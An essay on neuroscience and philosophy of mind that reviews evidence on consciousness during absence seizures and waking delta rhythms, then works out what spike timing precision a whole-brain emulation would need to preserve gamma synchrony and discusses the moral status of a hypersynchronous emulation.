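In 1986, the neurologist Pierre Gloor asked whether patients who do not respond during a seizure and cannot recall it afterward are unconscious, or just unable to move, speak and form memories. *Consciousness and epilepsy* (Blumenfeld, 2005) reviews decades of experiments on absence seizures that bear on this question.

To answer a question, a patient has to hear it, understand it, decide on a reply and speak. A seizure can interrupt any of these steps. During absence seizures, patients are most often able to keep up repetitive tapping and least often able to answer questions, with reaction tests and counting aloud in between. Some patients who could not speak still looked towards the examiner. Others said nothing during the seizure but remembered the question or command afterwards and responded appropriately. A test based only on immediate responses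 would have counted them as unconscious.

Memory is an unreliable guide too. In some of the experiments, patients forgot things they had been shown up to 14 seconds before the seizure began, when they were awake and presumably conscious, though other researchers found no such effect. If a seizure can erase the memory of an earlier experience, patients who remember nothing from the seizure itself may still have had experiences during it.

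A correct response during a seizure is more informative than a missing one, although people can do some simple things automatically. *Understanding of Consciousness in Absence Seizures* (2024), a literature review, calls responsiveness and recall "surrogates for consciousness". It also describes a proposal that patients become introspective rather than unconscious, because strong alpha activity in frontal areas blocks signals from outside. The evidence for this is thin, since alpha activity does not show whether someone is thinking and patients typically recall no thoughts from the seizure. Researchers could question patients as soon as a seizure ends, as sleep researchers do when they wake people, but someone who had forgotten an experience would give the same answer as someone who never had one.

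The claim that some people are unconscious during generalised seizures is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one. A synchrony theorist who denied it on these grounds would probably also have to deny that people are unconscious in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. The theorist would then be claiming that people have experiences whenever synchrony is widespread, but in many cases cannot express or remember them.

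### Similar discharges, different performance

In *Mechanism of impaired consciousness in absence seizures*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2016) asked why some absence seizures impair performance and others do not. They recorded 1,032 seizures in 39 patients aged 6 to 19, using EEG and functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation. Patients watched letters appear on a screen once a second and pressed a button for every letter in the easier task, or only for an X in the harder one.

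During seizures, correct responses fell on average from 83 to 58 per cent on the easier task and from 84 to 36 per cent on the harder one. But patients responded to nearly all the targets in some seizures and to almost none in others. The team called a seizure "spared" if patients responded to more than 75 per cent of targets and "impaired" if they responded to fewer than 25 per cent.

Both kinds showed spike-and-wave discharges with a similar distribution over the head, but the impaired seizures were more intense:

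| Measure | Spared | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Slow EEG power, front of head | 24.8 × baseline | 50.4 × baseline |
| Slow EEG power, middle | 13.3 × baseline | 35.4 × baseline |
| Slow EEG power, back | 24.6 × baseline | 41.6 × baseline |
| fMRI change, default-mode network | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| fMRI change, task-positive network | 0.39% | 0.53% |
| fMRI change, sensorimotor areas and thalamus | 0.34% | 0.41% |
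| Average duration | 3.8 s | 7.9 s |

The default-mode network comprises brain areas that are most active at rest, and the task-positive network is active when people attend to a task. Seizures that caused impairment lasted longer than those that did not, but duration does not fully explain the impairment. Their EEG signal was also stronger from the start, and their fMRI signal differed about ten seconds before the discharge began.

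In 2005, Blumenfeld suggested that absence seizures impair consciousness by disrupting particular networks and sparing others. The 2016 study, which he co-wrote, points instead to the intensity of the seizure across most of the brain. The evidence is weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because the main analysis treated seizures from the same patient as independent. Only 11 patients had both kinds of seizure during fMRI. Their seizures with impairment again showed larger changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The EEG comparison used 56 seizures from ten patients.

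Greater EEG power could mean that more neurons took part, that each was more active or that they were more synchronised. *Understanding of Consciousness in Absence Seizures* describes an EEG study that found a more direct sign of synchrony. Delta-band connectivity between the thalamus and several areas towards the back of the cortex was stronger in absence seizures than in discharges with no visible effect on behaviour. This resembles the pattern in focal seizures that impair awareness. However, scalp electrodes are far from the thalamus and detect its activity poorly, so that activity has to be estimated.

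The seizures during which patients kept responding matter most for the objection. In these seizures, the slow rhythm at the front of the head was about 25 times as powerful as at baseline. Patients might have managed the easier task by tapping once a second without reading the letters, but that would not work on the harder task, which they could also still do during some seizures.

The same review describes a machine-learning model by Springer and colleagues that used the EEG before and during each discharge to classify whether the discharge impaired behaviour. Every discharge that the model classified as impairing did impair behaviour, although this result needs to be confirmed in a larger group. The EEG thus seems to contain information about responsiveness that a neurologist cannot see in the characteristic spike-and-wave shape.

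### What reaches the cortex during a seizure

One explanation for unresponsiveness is that the seizure blocks sensory signals before they reach the cortex. Chipaux, Vercueil and colleagues (2013), in *Persistence of Cortical Sensory Processing during Absence Seizures*, tested this by flashing a light twice a second at 13 children with drug-resistant absence epilepsy. The children never responded during a seizure and did not remember the flashes. But their visual cortex still reacted, with an average response of 18.0 microvolts during seizures and 6.2 between them.

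The larger response does not necessarily mean that the cortex processed the flashes better. Averaging the EEG at random moments produced no similar wave, so the discharges did not create the response by chance. But if a flash slightly shifted the timing of the next discharge, part of that discharge would remain in the average and make the response look larger.

Recordings from inside neurons avoid this problem. Chipaux and colleagues blew puffs of air at the whiskers of rats with inherited absence epilepsy and recorded from the area of cortex that processes touch. A puff made responsive neurons fire on 37 per cent of trials during seizures and 43 per cent between them, a difference that was not significant. Voltage changes too small to trigger a spike were larger during seizures. The rats were lightly sedated, but their results, like the children's, show that the first signal reaches the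 cortex.

Awareness may fail at a later stage. Chipaux and colleagues suggest that a stimulus needs about half a second of further processing before a person becomes aware of it. At 3 discharges a second, the next discharge always arrives within a third of a second after the stimulus and could cut that processing short.

In *EEG-fMRI in awake rat and whole-brain simulations show decreased brain responsiveness*, Stenroos, Guillemain and colleagues (2023) imaged the whole brain in the same strain of rats. They used an unusually quiet scan because these rats have seizures only when awake and calm. Between seizures, light activated the visual pathways and parts of the frontal cortex. Light produced a significant response in 136 per cent more image points between seizures than during them, and puffs of air at the whiskers did so in 179 per cent more. During seizures, the signal in the visual and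 touch areas fell below baseline, but the response of the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, changed little.

This may not contradict the results from single neurons, because an electrode can detect a response that lasts a few hundredths of a second, whereas fMRI follows blood flow over several seconds. The cortical signal also fell in seizures without any stimulus, so each stimulus may have produced a brief response that was too small to outweigh the general drop in activity. Stenroos and colleagues conclude that seizures restrict sensory processing without fully abolishing it. In their computer model, too, the effects of stimulating the visual cortex spread much less during a seizure, because the synchronous rhythm continued almost unchanged.

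Similarly, in deep sleep the cortex reacts strongly to a weak magnetic pulse, but the reaction stays local. This makes it more plausible that a rat or child in a severe absence seizure is unaware of the stimulus. It does not rule out an experience unrelated to the stimulus, such as a thought or mental image.

Rats are also not entirely cut off from the outside world during these discharges. *Interruption of rat absence seizures by auditory stimulation* cites evidence that rodents' discharges became shorter when a food reward followed each one, which suggests the animals had some control over them.

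### Strong delta rhythms in awake children

Angelman syndrome is a rare genetic disorder that causes severe intellectual disability and often epilepsy. Most people with the syndrome never develop functional speech, but they gesture, imitate others and act with evident purpose. When children with the syndrome are awake, their EEG is full of large delta waves, at 1 to 4 cycles a second. Their EEG power at 2.8 cycles a second is more than 1,000 per cent higher than in typical children.

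*High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* (Frohlich, Bird and colleagues, 2020) compared the waking and sleeping EEGs of 35 children with the syndrome, aged 1 to 10. It measured Lempel-Ziv complexity and multiscale entropy, which indicates how unpredictable a signal is at different timescales. Both were higher when the children were awake, except for entropy at the slowest timescales.

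The team then ran a stricter comparison, using the parts of each child's waking EEG with the strongest delta waves and the parts of the sleeping EEG least likely to include dreams. They judged the likelihood of dreaming by the balance of slow and fast activity over the parietal cortex. Both measures were still higher in waking, typically by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Differences in delta power between waking and sleep did not explain the result.

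Muscle activity might explain some of the difference in Lempel-Ziv complexity, since awake children tense their neck muscles and this adds fast, irregular signals to the EEG. Frohlich and colleagues saw signs of such contamination at higher frequencies. But the difference was largest at low frequencies, where muscles should have much less effect.

The study also had no typical children for comparison, so it cannot show whether complexity in Angelman syndrome is close to normal. Technicians identified sleep from behaviour alone, and some recordings may have included unnoticed absence seizures. The measures treat each electrode separately, so they capture how varied the signals are but not how well the brain works as a whole.

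Even so, the children are a clear counterexample to the idea that strong delta waves mean unconsciousness. Sleep raised their delta power by at most 162 per cent, far less than the difference between them and typical children when both are awake. In *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness*, Frohlich, Chiang and colleagues (2022) later argued that conscious states with very different patterns of cortical activity have complexity in common.

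### Other waking brains with slow waves

Frohlich, Toker and Monti (2021), in *Consciousness Among Delta Waves*, collected many other cases of tall delta waves in people who were awake or responsive. These are some of the more informative ones:

| People | Slow activity | Signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| A girl followed for nine years from age 8 | Persistent discharges at 2.5–3.5 cycles a second | No disturbance of consciousness |
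| Two patients with "phantom" absences | EEG typical of an absence seizure | Only mild problems with attention and planning |
| 18 adults with electrodes inside the skull | Delta waves at 10.5% of electrodes on average, usually for days | Awake throughout |
| 90 patients given the anaesthetic propofol | Strong frontal delta waves in three who responded | Squeezed a hand on command |
| People roused after the sedative GHB | Tall delta and theta waves | Responsive for 10–15 seconds |

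The review also covers Rett syndrome, some severe childhood epilepsies, mitochondrial disease, schizophrenia, liver disease and delirium after surgery. The quality of this evidence varies, since older reports often describe an EEG without measuring it, and some do not state clearly that the patient was awake. Many of the patients were also confused. Among 157 EEGs from people with liver disease and related conditions, 21 showed waves at 2 cycles a second, and more than half of those came from people with advanced confusion.

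The girl is the most relevant case for the objection, because her discharges had about the same frequency as those of an absence seizure. In the adults with electrodes inside their skulls, the delta waves were mostly outside the area where seizures began, so epileptic tissue alone does not explain them. But about nine in ten electrodes recorded no delta waves, which suggests that most of the cortex was working normally.

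The propofol patients might have stayed responsive because their slow waves were mainly at the front of the head. This would fit the idea that areas at the back of the cortex matter most for consciousness. But one man with delirium had delta waves only at the back of the head when his eyes were open, and he was awake.

### Varied activity beneath a tall wave

A tall wave can come from a minority of neurons. Frohlich and colleagues compare it to a small group in a sports arena whose chanting drowns out everyone else's conversations. Suppose an electrode adds up equally strong signals from 10,000 neurons. If 500 of them are in perfect step and the other 9,500 vary independently, the power of the combined signal is

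500² + 9,500 = 259,500

The 500 synchronised neurons make up only 5 per cent of the population but contribute 250,000 of this total, or 96 per cent. Without synchrony, the total would be 10,000. Synchronising one neuron in 20 therefore makes the signal about 26 times as powerful, while the other 19 can still vary.

The slow waves of Angelman syndrome probably don't come from a single group of this kind. One source would make the waves at different electrodes rise and fall together, but delta coherence between electrodes is about the same as in typical children. Several local groups, each with its own rhythm, would fit better. The waves may also be tall partly for a reason unrelated to synchrony. Neurons in Angelman syndrome have fewer dendritic spines, the small projections that receive input, and this may raise their electrical resistance, so that the same current produces a larger voltage.

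This helps the refined synchrony claim. If most neurons in these children are free to vary, their cortex may be largely desynchronised even though the EEG appears to show the opposite. Faster assemblies could then form and dissolve while the slow wave continues.

But the results do not show that such assemblies exist, because Frohlich and colleagues did not test whether fast synchrony changed with what the children saw or heard. Integrated information theory can explain the same results if the brain keeps a large repertoire of states. Recordings from inside the skull would test both views more strictly. If nearly all cortical neurons followed one slow rhythm in an awake, purposeful child, Singer could no longer treat global slow synchrony as incompatible with consciousness. He would have to show that fast, selective timing survived within each slow cycle, and Tononi would have to show that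 the neurons could still respond in many different ways.

Frohlich, Toker and Monti suggest measuring the perturbational complexity index in children with Angelman syndrome, if magnetic stimulation is safe for them. A high score while the children are awake would show that the cortex can respond in varied ways despite the delta waves. A low score would be a serious problem for the index and for the idea that consciousness requires such responses.

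### What an EEG cannot establish by itself

A strong slow rhythm guarantees neither consciousness nor its absence. Some people are awake while their EEG shows tall, slow waves, so such an EEG is not enough to conclude that the whole cortex is synchronised and the person is unconscious. But one unconscious person with widespread synchrony would still refute the claim that any widespread synchrony is sufficient for consciousness.

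That conclusion requires separate evidence for synchrony and for unconsciousness. Synchrony has to be measured by recording from many neurons, as McCafferty and colleagues did in rats, or from many sites inside the brain. To establish unconsciousness, researchers need to test the person during the seizure in question and ask afterwards what they remember. Guo and colleagues classified 139 seizures as spared and 160 as impaired, so counting every discharge as a loss of consciousness would probably have been wrong nearly half the time.

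## What timing a brain emulation would have to preserve

An engineer could not check a brain emulation's timing from its EEG alone, because very different patterns of firing can add up to the same wave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only needs to match a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report leaves consciousness aside and treats the level of detail needed as an open question. For timing, the refined synchrony claim gives a fairly precise answer. Errors of a few milliseconds would damage gamma synchrony, although a model of a seizure could tolerate errors of ten milliseconds or more.

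### Four requirements

On the refined claim, an emulation has to reproduce:

1. *Which neurons synchronise for which stimulus.* If the neurons for "red" and "square" fire together when the original person sees a red square, their counterparts must do so when the emulation receives the same input.
2. *Which neurons stay apart.* The neurons for a green cross must not join them, and most of the remaining activity must stay uncorrelated.
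3. *How fast the groupings change.* At Singer's pace of about four a second, a grouping has at most 250 milliseconds to form, affect other neurons and dissolve, which is ten cycles at 40 cycles a second.
4. *Over what distances they extend.* Synchrony has to hold within a patch of cortex and between distant areas, with the right time lags.

Matching the brain's average synchrony would not be enough. Suppose the phase-locking value is 0.6 for neurons in the same assembly and 0.1 for neurons in different ones. The person sees a red square with a green cross, and then the same shapes with their colours swapped:

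| Pair | Red square, green cross | Green square, red cross | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and square | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Green and cross | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Green and square | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Red and cross | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

An emulation with a value of 0.35 for all four pairs in both scenes would have the right average at the right frequency, but its timing would carry no information about which colour belongs to which shape.

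Copying the wiring would not guarantee the right groupings either. Singer cites evidence that more than 60 per cent of the possible links between cortical areas exist, and argues that the brain configures its working networks "on the fly" from these connections. The same anatomy therefore allows many groupings, and which one occurs depends partly on the chemical systems that regulate arousal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave these systems out.

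### How much jitter gamma synchrony can tolerate

Jitter is random error in the time at which a neuron fires. A spike that comes ε seconds late shifts by 2πfε radians in a rhythm of f cycles a second. In the arrow picture of phase locking, each spike's arrow turns by that angle. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the turns to either side cancel, but the average arrow becomes shorter. Its length is multiplied by

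⟨exp(i 2πfε)⟩ = exp(−(2πfs)² / 2)

This is the fraction of a neuron's original phase locking that remains:

| Jitter (s) | 3 cycles a second | 40 cycles a second | 80 cycles a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 ms | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 5 ms | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 10 ms | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

An emulation with 10 milliseconds of timing jitter could reproduce the rhythm of an absence seizure or the slow oscillation almost perfectly and still lose nearly all its gamma coordination. Ten milliseconds is only 3 per cent of a cycle at 3 cycles a second, the typical rate of an absence seizure, but 40 per cent of a cycle at 40 cycles a second, which is in the gamma range.

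The table describes how well one neuron follows a rhythm. If two neurons have equal, independent jitter, the locking between them is multiplied by the square of the single-neuron factor. At 40 cycles a second, 3 milliseconds of jitter leaves 57 per cent of the locking and 5 milliseconds leaves 21 per cent. Keeping 90 per cent at this frequency requires jitter below about 1.3 milliseconds.

A large population can hide the loss of precise spike timing. Suppose 10,000 neurons each fire once per cycle at 40 cycles a second, in step except for 10 milliseconds of jitter. The jitter greatly weakens their combined rhythm, but the rhythm still has about 19 times the power that randomly timed spikes would produce. The emulation's EEG could therefore show a gamma rhythm that its individual neurons barely follow.

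Computers can keep time this precisely. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) uses time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and rounding spike times to these steps has almost no effect on locking at 40 cycles a second. Steps of 10 milliseconds would reduce the locking to 0.76 of its original strength and make some spikes coincide when they should not. Errors are more likely to come from incorrect biological values, such as connection strengths or signal delays.

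### Where the formula stops applying

The calculation assumes that each neuron's error is independent of the others. Shifting every spike by the same 20 milliseconds does no harm, because all the timing relations stay the same. Running the whole emulation at half speed is also harmless, at least within the emulation's own simulated time. But adding a delay to every connection could change the rhythm itself, because signals that travel around a loop would take longer to return.

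Timing errors that neurons share within one area would leave synchrony there intact but weaken it between areas. A constant error between two areas is harder to detect because it does not change the phase-locking value. If signals always arrive 5 milliseconds late, the lag at 40 cycles a second is wrong by 72 degrees, and the signals may arrive when the receiving neurons are inhibited. A test of an emulation therefore has to compare lags as well as phase-locking values.

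The formula also treats jitter as something added to a finished recording. In a running emulation, each mistimed spike affects what other neurons do next. A strong inhibitory rhythm might resynchronize stray neurons in every cycle, which would make the network more tolerant of jitter than the table suggests. Or a late input might fail to make a neuron fire, and the error would spread. The dominant effect probably differs between networks, so engineers would have to measure it.

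Real cortical neurons can be precise enough for these limits to matter. In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Mainen and Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. With a constant current, the spike times drifted apart across trials, but with a current that fluctuated like natural input, they could repeat to within a millisecond. Bair and Koch found in 1996 that motion-sensitive neurons in awake monkeys responded to rapidly changing motion with a precision of a few milliseconds, but were less precise for steady motion. Both studies measured timing relative to an input or stimulus. Two neurons whose timing varies more than this across trials can still fire closely together if their timing varies in the same way.

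An emulation does not have to be more precise than the brain it copies. If a neuron naturally has 3 milliseconds of jitter and the emulation independently adds another 3, the total is 4.2 milliseconds, because the squares of independent errors add. Locking at 40 cycles a second then falls from 0.75 to 0.57. If the emulation reproduces the natural jitter and adds none of its own, locking stays at 0.75.

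### Why an exact copy of the spikes is unnecessary

A brain does not produce exactly the same spikes each time it sees the same picture. The gamma rhythm may be at a different phase when the picture appears, and some neurons will skip cycles they did not skip before. The refined claim concerns the relations between neurons, so an emulation would satisfy it if the same groups of neurons synchronised for the same stimuli, with similar strength, lags and duration.

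Testing whether an emulation preserves the brain's neural assemblies takes many trials. A neuron that fires five times a second fires about once in 250 milliseconds, far too little to show whether it belongs to an assembly. A hundred presentations of the same picture would provide about 125 spikes. Researchers could then split the recordings from the original brain in half and measure how well the assemblies in one half predict those in the other. If the emulation's assemblies predicted the brain's about as well, the emulation would match the brain as closely as the data can show.

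Nobody has the recordings for such a comparison across a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers up to about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but it often takes only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to follow a rhythm of 40 cycles a second. Electrodes are precise to the millisecond but typically reach only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. For now, researchers would have to test the timing of an emulated mammalian brain on a small sample of its neurons.

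Average firing rates are much easier to compare than spike times. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a fly-brain model on a chip designed for spiking networks. Random input made the spike times differ from run to run, so the team compared each neuron's expected firing rate instead. This is a reasonable check that a model runs correctly on new hardware, but two networks can have identical firing rates even if completely different groups of neurons fire together in each.

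### Seizures and slow waves without spikes

Some whole-brain models are mean-field models, which use equations for the average activity of a population of neurons instead of simulating each neuron. Stenroos and colleagues used one with 496 regions to simulate absence seizures in rats. The model switches from a waking-like state to spike-and-wave discharges when they strengthen the adaptation current, which makes neurons harder to excite after they have been active.

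Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) ran a similar simulation of the human cortex, divided into 68 regions, in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*. With the adaptation parameter at 0 picoamperes, the regions were largely out of step and their combined activity was strongest near 10 cycles a second, as in relaxed wakefulness. At 60 picoamperes, slow waves appeared and the regions became more synchronised.

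*High-Density Exploration of Activity States in a Multi-Area Brain Model* uses seven equations per region in place of 10,000 spiking neurons, or 476 equations for 680,000 neurons in total. Each region has one firing rate for its excitatory neurons and one for its inhibitory neurons, so the model cannot represent "red" neurons firing separately from "green" ones in the same region. Yet it produces slow waves that resemble those of sleep, and its responses to a simulated pulse are more complex in the waking-like state, as measured by the perturbational complexity index. An emulation could pass both checks without any stimulus-specific synchrony between individual neurons.

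### The large spiking simulations of 2025 and 2026

Much larger models do simulate individual neurons. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The published animation shows it in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that running such a simulation "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

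*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated resting activity at the scale of the human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, in a normal and an epileptic condition. It plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the area of cortex that processes touch. Firing was steady and largely asynchronous in the normal condition and more clustered in the epileptic one. The two conditions differed in overall dynamics, and the simulation presented no objects whose features the neurons could group.

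CerebroSim is also unlikely to show stimulus-specific synchrony because of how it sets up its connections. It uses brain scans to determine how strongly small blocks of tissue connect, but it picks the individual synapses at random and draws their strengths and delays from normal distributions. A person's brain has presumably learned to link neurons that represent related features. Random synapses would not preserve those links, even if the total number of connections between two areas were right.

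*Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* describes a 297,812-neuron model of one hemisphere. Random input produced waves that travelled across the cortex. The waves were stronger with realistic connections than with purely local or uniform ones. The input did not represent different objects, so the waves cannot show whether synchrony depends on the stimulus.

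Some fly models come closer to the right kind of experiment because they receive different stimuli. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) simulated visual input to a model of 138,639 neurons and measured which orientations the neurons preferred. Such a preference is a form of selective firing, which a network can have without selective synchrony.

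*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 172,433 fly neurons. With the fly's wiring unadjusted, each of two odours activated 68 per cent of the model's Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The most active cells were also largely the same for both odours. The team had to scale the output of one class of neurons down to 15 per cent before the responses became sparse and specific. A network built from a nearly complete wiring diagram can therefore still be in the wrong state. This model was too active, but the study did not show that it was too synchronous.

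None of these simulations appears to have demonstrated stimulus-specific synchrony, and most did not look for it. But in 1991, Sporns, Tononi and Edelman built a small model of visual grouping in which neurons that responded to the same figure fired in a correlated way, separately from those that responded to the background. Researchers would have to find out whether the same can happen in a large model built from a particular brain.

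### Testing an emulation's timing

Researchers should first check for unintended hypersynchrony, because it could invalidate every later result. In the mouse hemisphere model, changing the strength of excitatory connections moved the network from travelling waves to disordered firing and then to global synchrony. A modest error in one parameter might put an emulation into something like a seizure. Researchers should measure phase locking within and between areas, at slow and fast frequencies, during rest and tasks, and compare it with recordings from waking brains. Too little synchrony would also be a failure on the refined claim.

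The next step is to change the stimulus. Researchers could show an emulated visual cortex the bars from the early cat experiments, and it should synchronise more strongly for the single long bar. Swapping the colours of the square and the cross is a stricter test, because the firing rates should hardly change. The emulation meets the central requirement if the synchronised pairs change as they did in the original brain, and do so within about 250 milliseconds.

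In an emulation, researchers could also jitter every spike by a known amount while holding firing rates fixed, which is hardly possible in a person. The software would delay each spike by a random amount. A control run would need the same average delay without the randomness, since longer delays alone can change a rhythm. Mistimed inputs would probably alter firing rates too, so the researchers would have to adjust the neurons' excitability to compensate.

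If the emulation begins to misreport what it sees as green squares and red crosses when the jitter reaches 3 to 5 milliseconds, that would be strong evidence that its perception relies on gamma timing. If it still reports everything correctly at 10 milliseconds, with its gamma groupings almost gone, a synchrony theorist could accept that consciousness does not need those groupings, or hold that the emulation has lost consciousness and still describes its experiences exactly as before. The second position is coherent, but nothing the emulation said or did could support it.

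Perturbation tests should be equally specific. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a brain model by its response to new disturbances as well as by its predictions of undisturbed activity. The response to one strong pulse is too general a test, as the 68-region model shows. A better test would delay only the spikes of the "red" neurons. If the two assemblies fire half a cycle apart at 40 cycles a second, a delay of 12.5 milliseconds should move "red" from the square to the cross. If the emulation then reports a red cross, timing determines the grouping rather than just accompanying it.

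Lifelike behaviour cannot replace these tests. In March 2026, Eon Systems presented a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and found food, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that it was an uploaded fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the simulated body already contained the routines for walking and grooming, so even random signals could have produced fly-like movement. It argues that neurons in an emulation should fire in the same "patterns, sequences, and rhythms" as in the living animal.

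### What other theories would require

A global workspace theorist would care about timing only as far as the broadcast of information between distant brain areas depends on it. If an emulation with 10 milliseconds of jitter could still report, remember and act on what it saw, the loss of gamma synchrony would be no reason to deny that it was conscious. Hypersynchrony would count against consciousness if it stopped the broadcast, as Bartolomei and Naccache think it does in some seizures.

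If consciousness depends only on firing rates, a brain emulation would not need to preserve fine timing. It would need the right neurons to fire at the right rates, averaged over perhaps tens or hundreds of milliseconds. That still requires fine spatial detail. A model with one excitatory rate for each of 68 regions would not meet this requirement, because it merges neurons that represent different things.

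Tononi has suggested that the timescale relevant to integrated information is tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In the rodent recordings, Φ peaked with windows of about 50 milliseconds. Jitter of 10 milliseconds would move only about one spike in six into a neighbouring window of that length, so the direct effect would be small. The indirect effect could be larger if neurons responded differently to the mistimed inputs.

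But integrated information theory also implies that an emulation on a conventional computer would not be conscious, however accurate its timing, because the transistors in an ordinary processor do not affect one another the way neurons do. An emulation on hardware whose physical connections reproduced the brain's might be conscious.

Synchrony theorists face the related question of whether spikes must coincide in simulated time or in physical time. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) mentions a detailed model of part of the rat cortex that needs about six days to simulate ten minutes of activity. At that speed, a 25-millisecond gamma cycle takes about 22 seconds to simulate. The computer may also process two spikes at different moments even though they are simultaneous in the model, and Feng and colleagues send some spikes across their machine well before the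 simulated time at which those spikes take effect.

If synchrony matters because inputs that arrive together have a greater effect, an emulation would have to preserve their timing in simulated time, since that is where the inputs combine. If consciousness is physical synchrony itself, perfect simulated timing would be irrelevant unless the hardware was synchronised too. Singer's account of how neurons communicate fits the first reading better. Closer To Truth's summary identifies consciousness with large-scale synchrony, and anyone who holds that view would have to choose between the two readings.

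### Moral status of a hypersynchronous emulation

Suppose nearly all the cortical neurons in an emulated human brain fall into a rhythm of 3 cycles a second, and the emulation stops responding. If emulations can be conscious at all, the comparison with seizures and deep sleep gives some reason to think this one is not conscious at that moment. That reason is stronger if simulated pulses also produce only simple responses, but weaker if the only evidence is the emulation's EEG, since some people remain aware during very strong slow waves.

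Temporary unconsciousness would not settle the emulation's moral status either. People keep their moral status during deep sleep and seizures, partly because they have lives and interests that continue afterwards. Changing a single parameter might return an emulation to a waking state, much as it does in the 68-region model. If the emulation had moral status before, it would be hard to explain why it should lose that status during a rhythm that its operators could stop.

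Hypersynchrony could also mean that the emulation was inaccurate from the start. Comparisons with the original person would then be less reliable as evidence for or against consciousness, and the emulation might feel nothing or have experiences unlike any human ones. Selective synchrony would not prove that a normal-looking emulation was conscious either, because it also occurs in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats.

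The evidence is too weak to justify keeping an emulation hypersynchronous as an anaesthetic so that developers can experiment on it without worrying about its welfare. If an emulation becomes hypersynchronous unexpectedly, saving its state and pausing it would be safer than letting it run on the assumption that it feels nothing.
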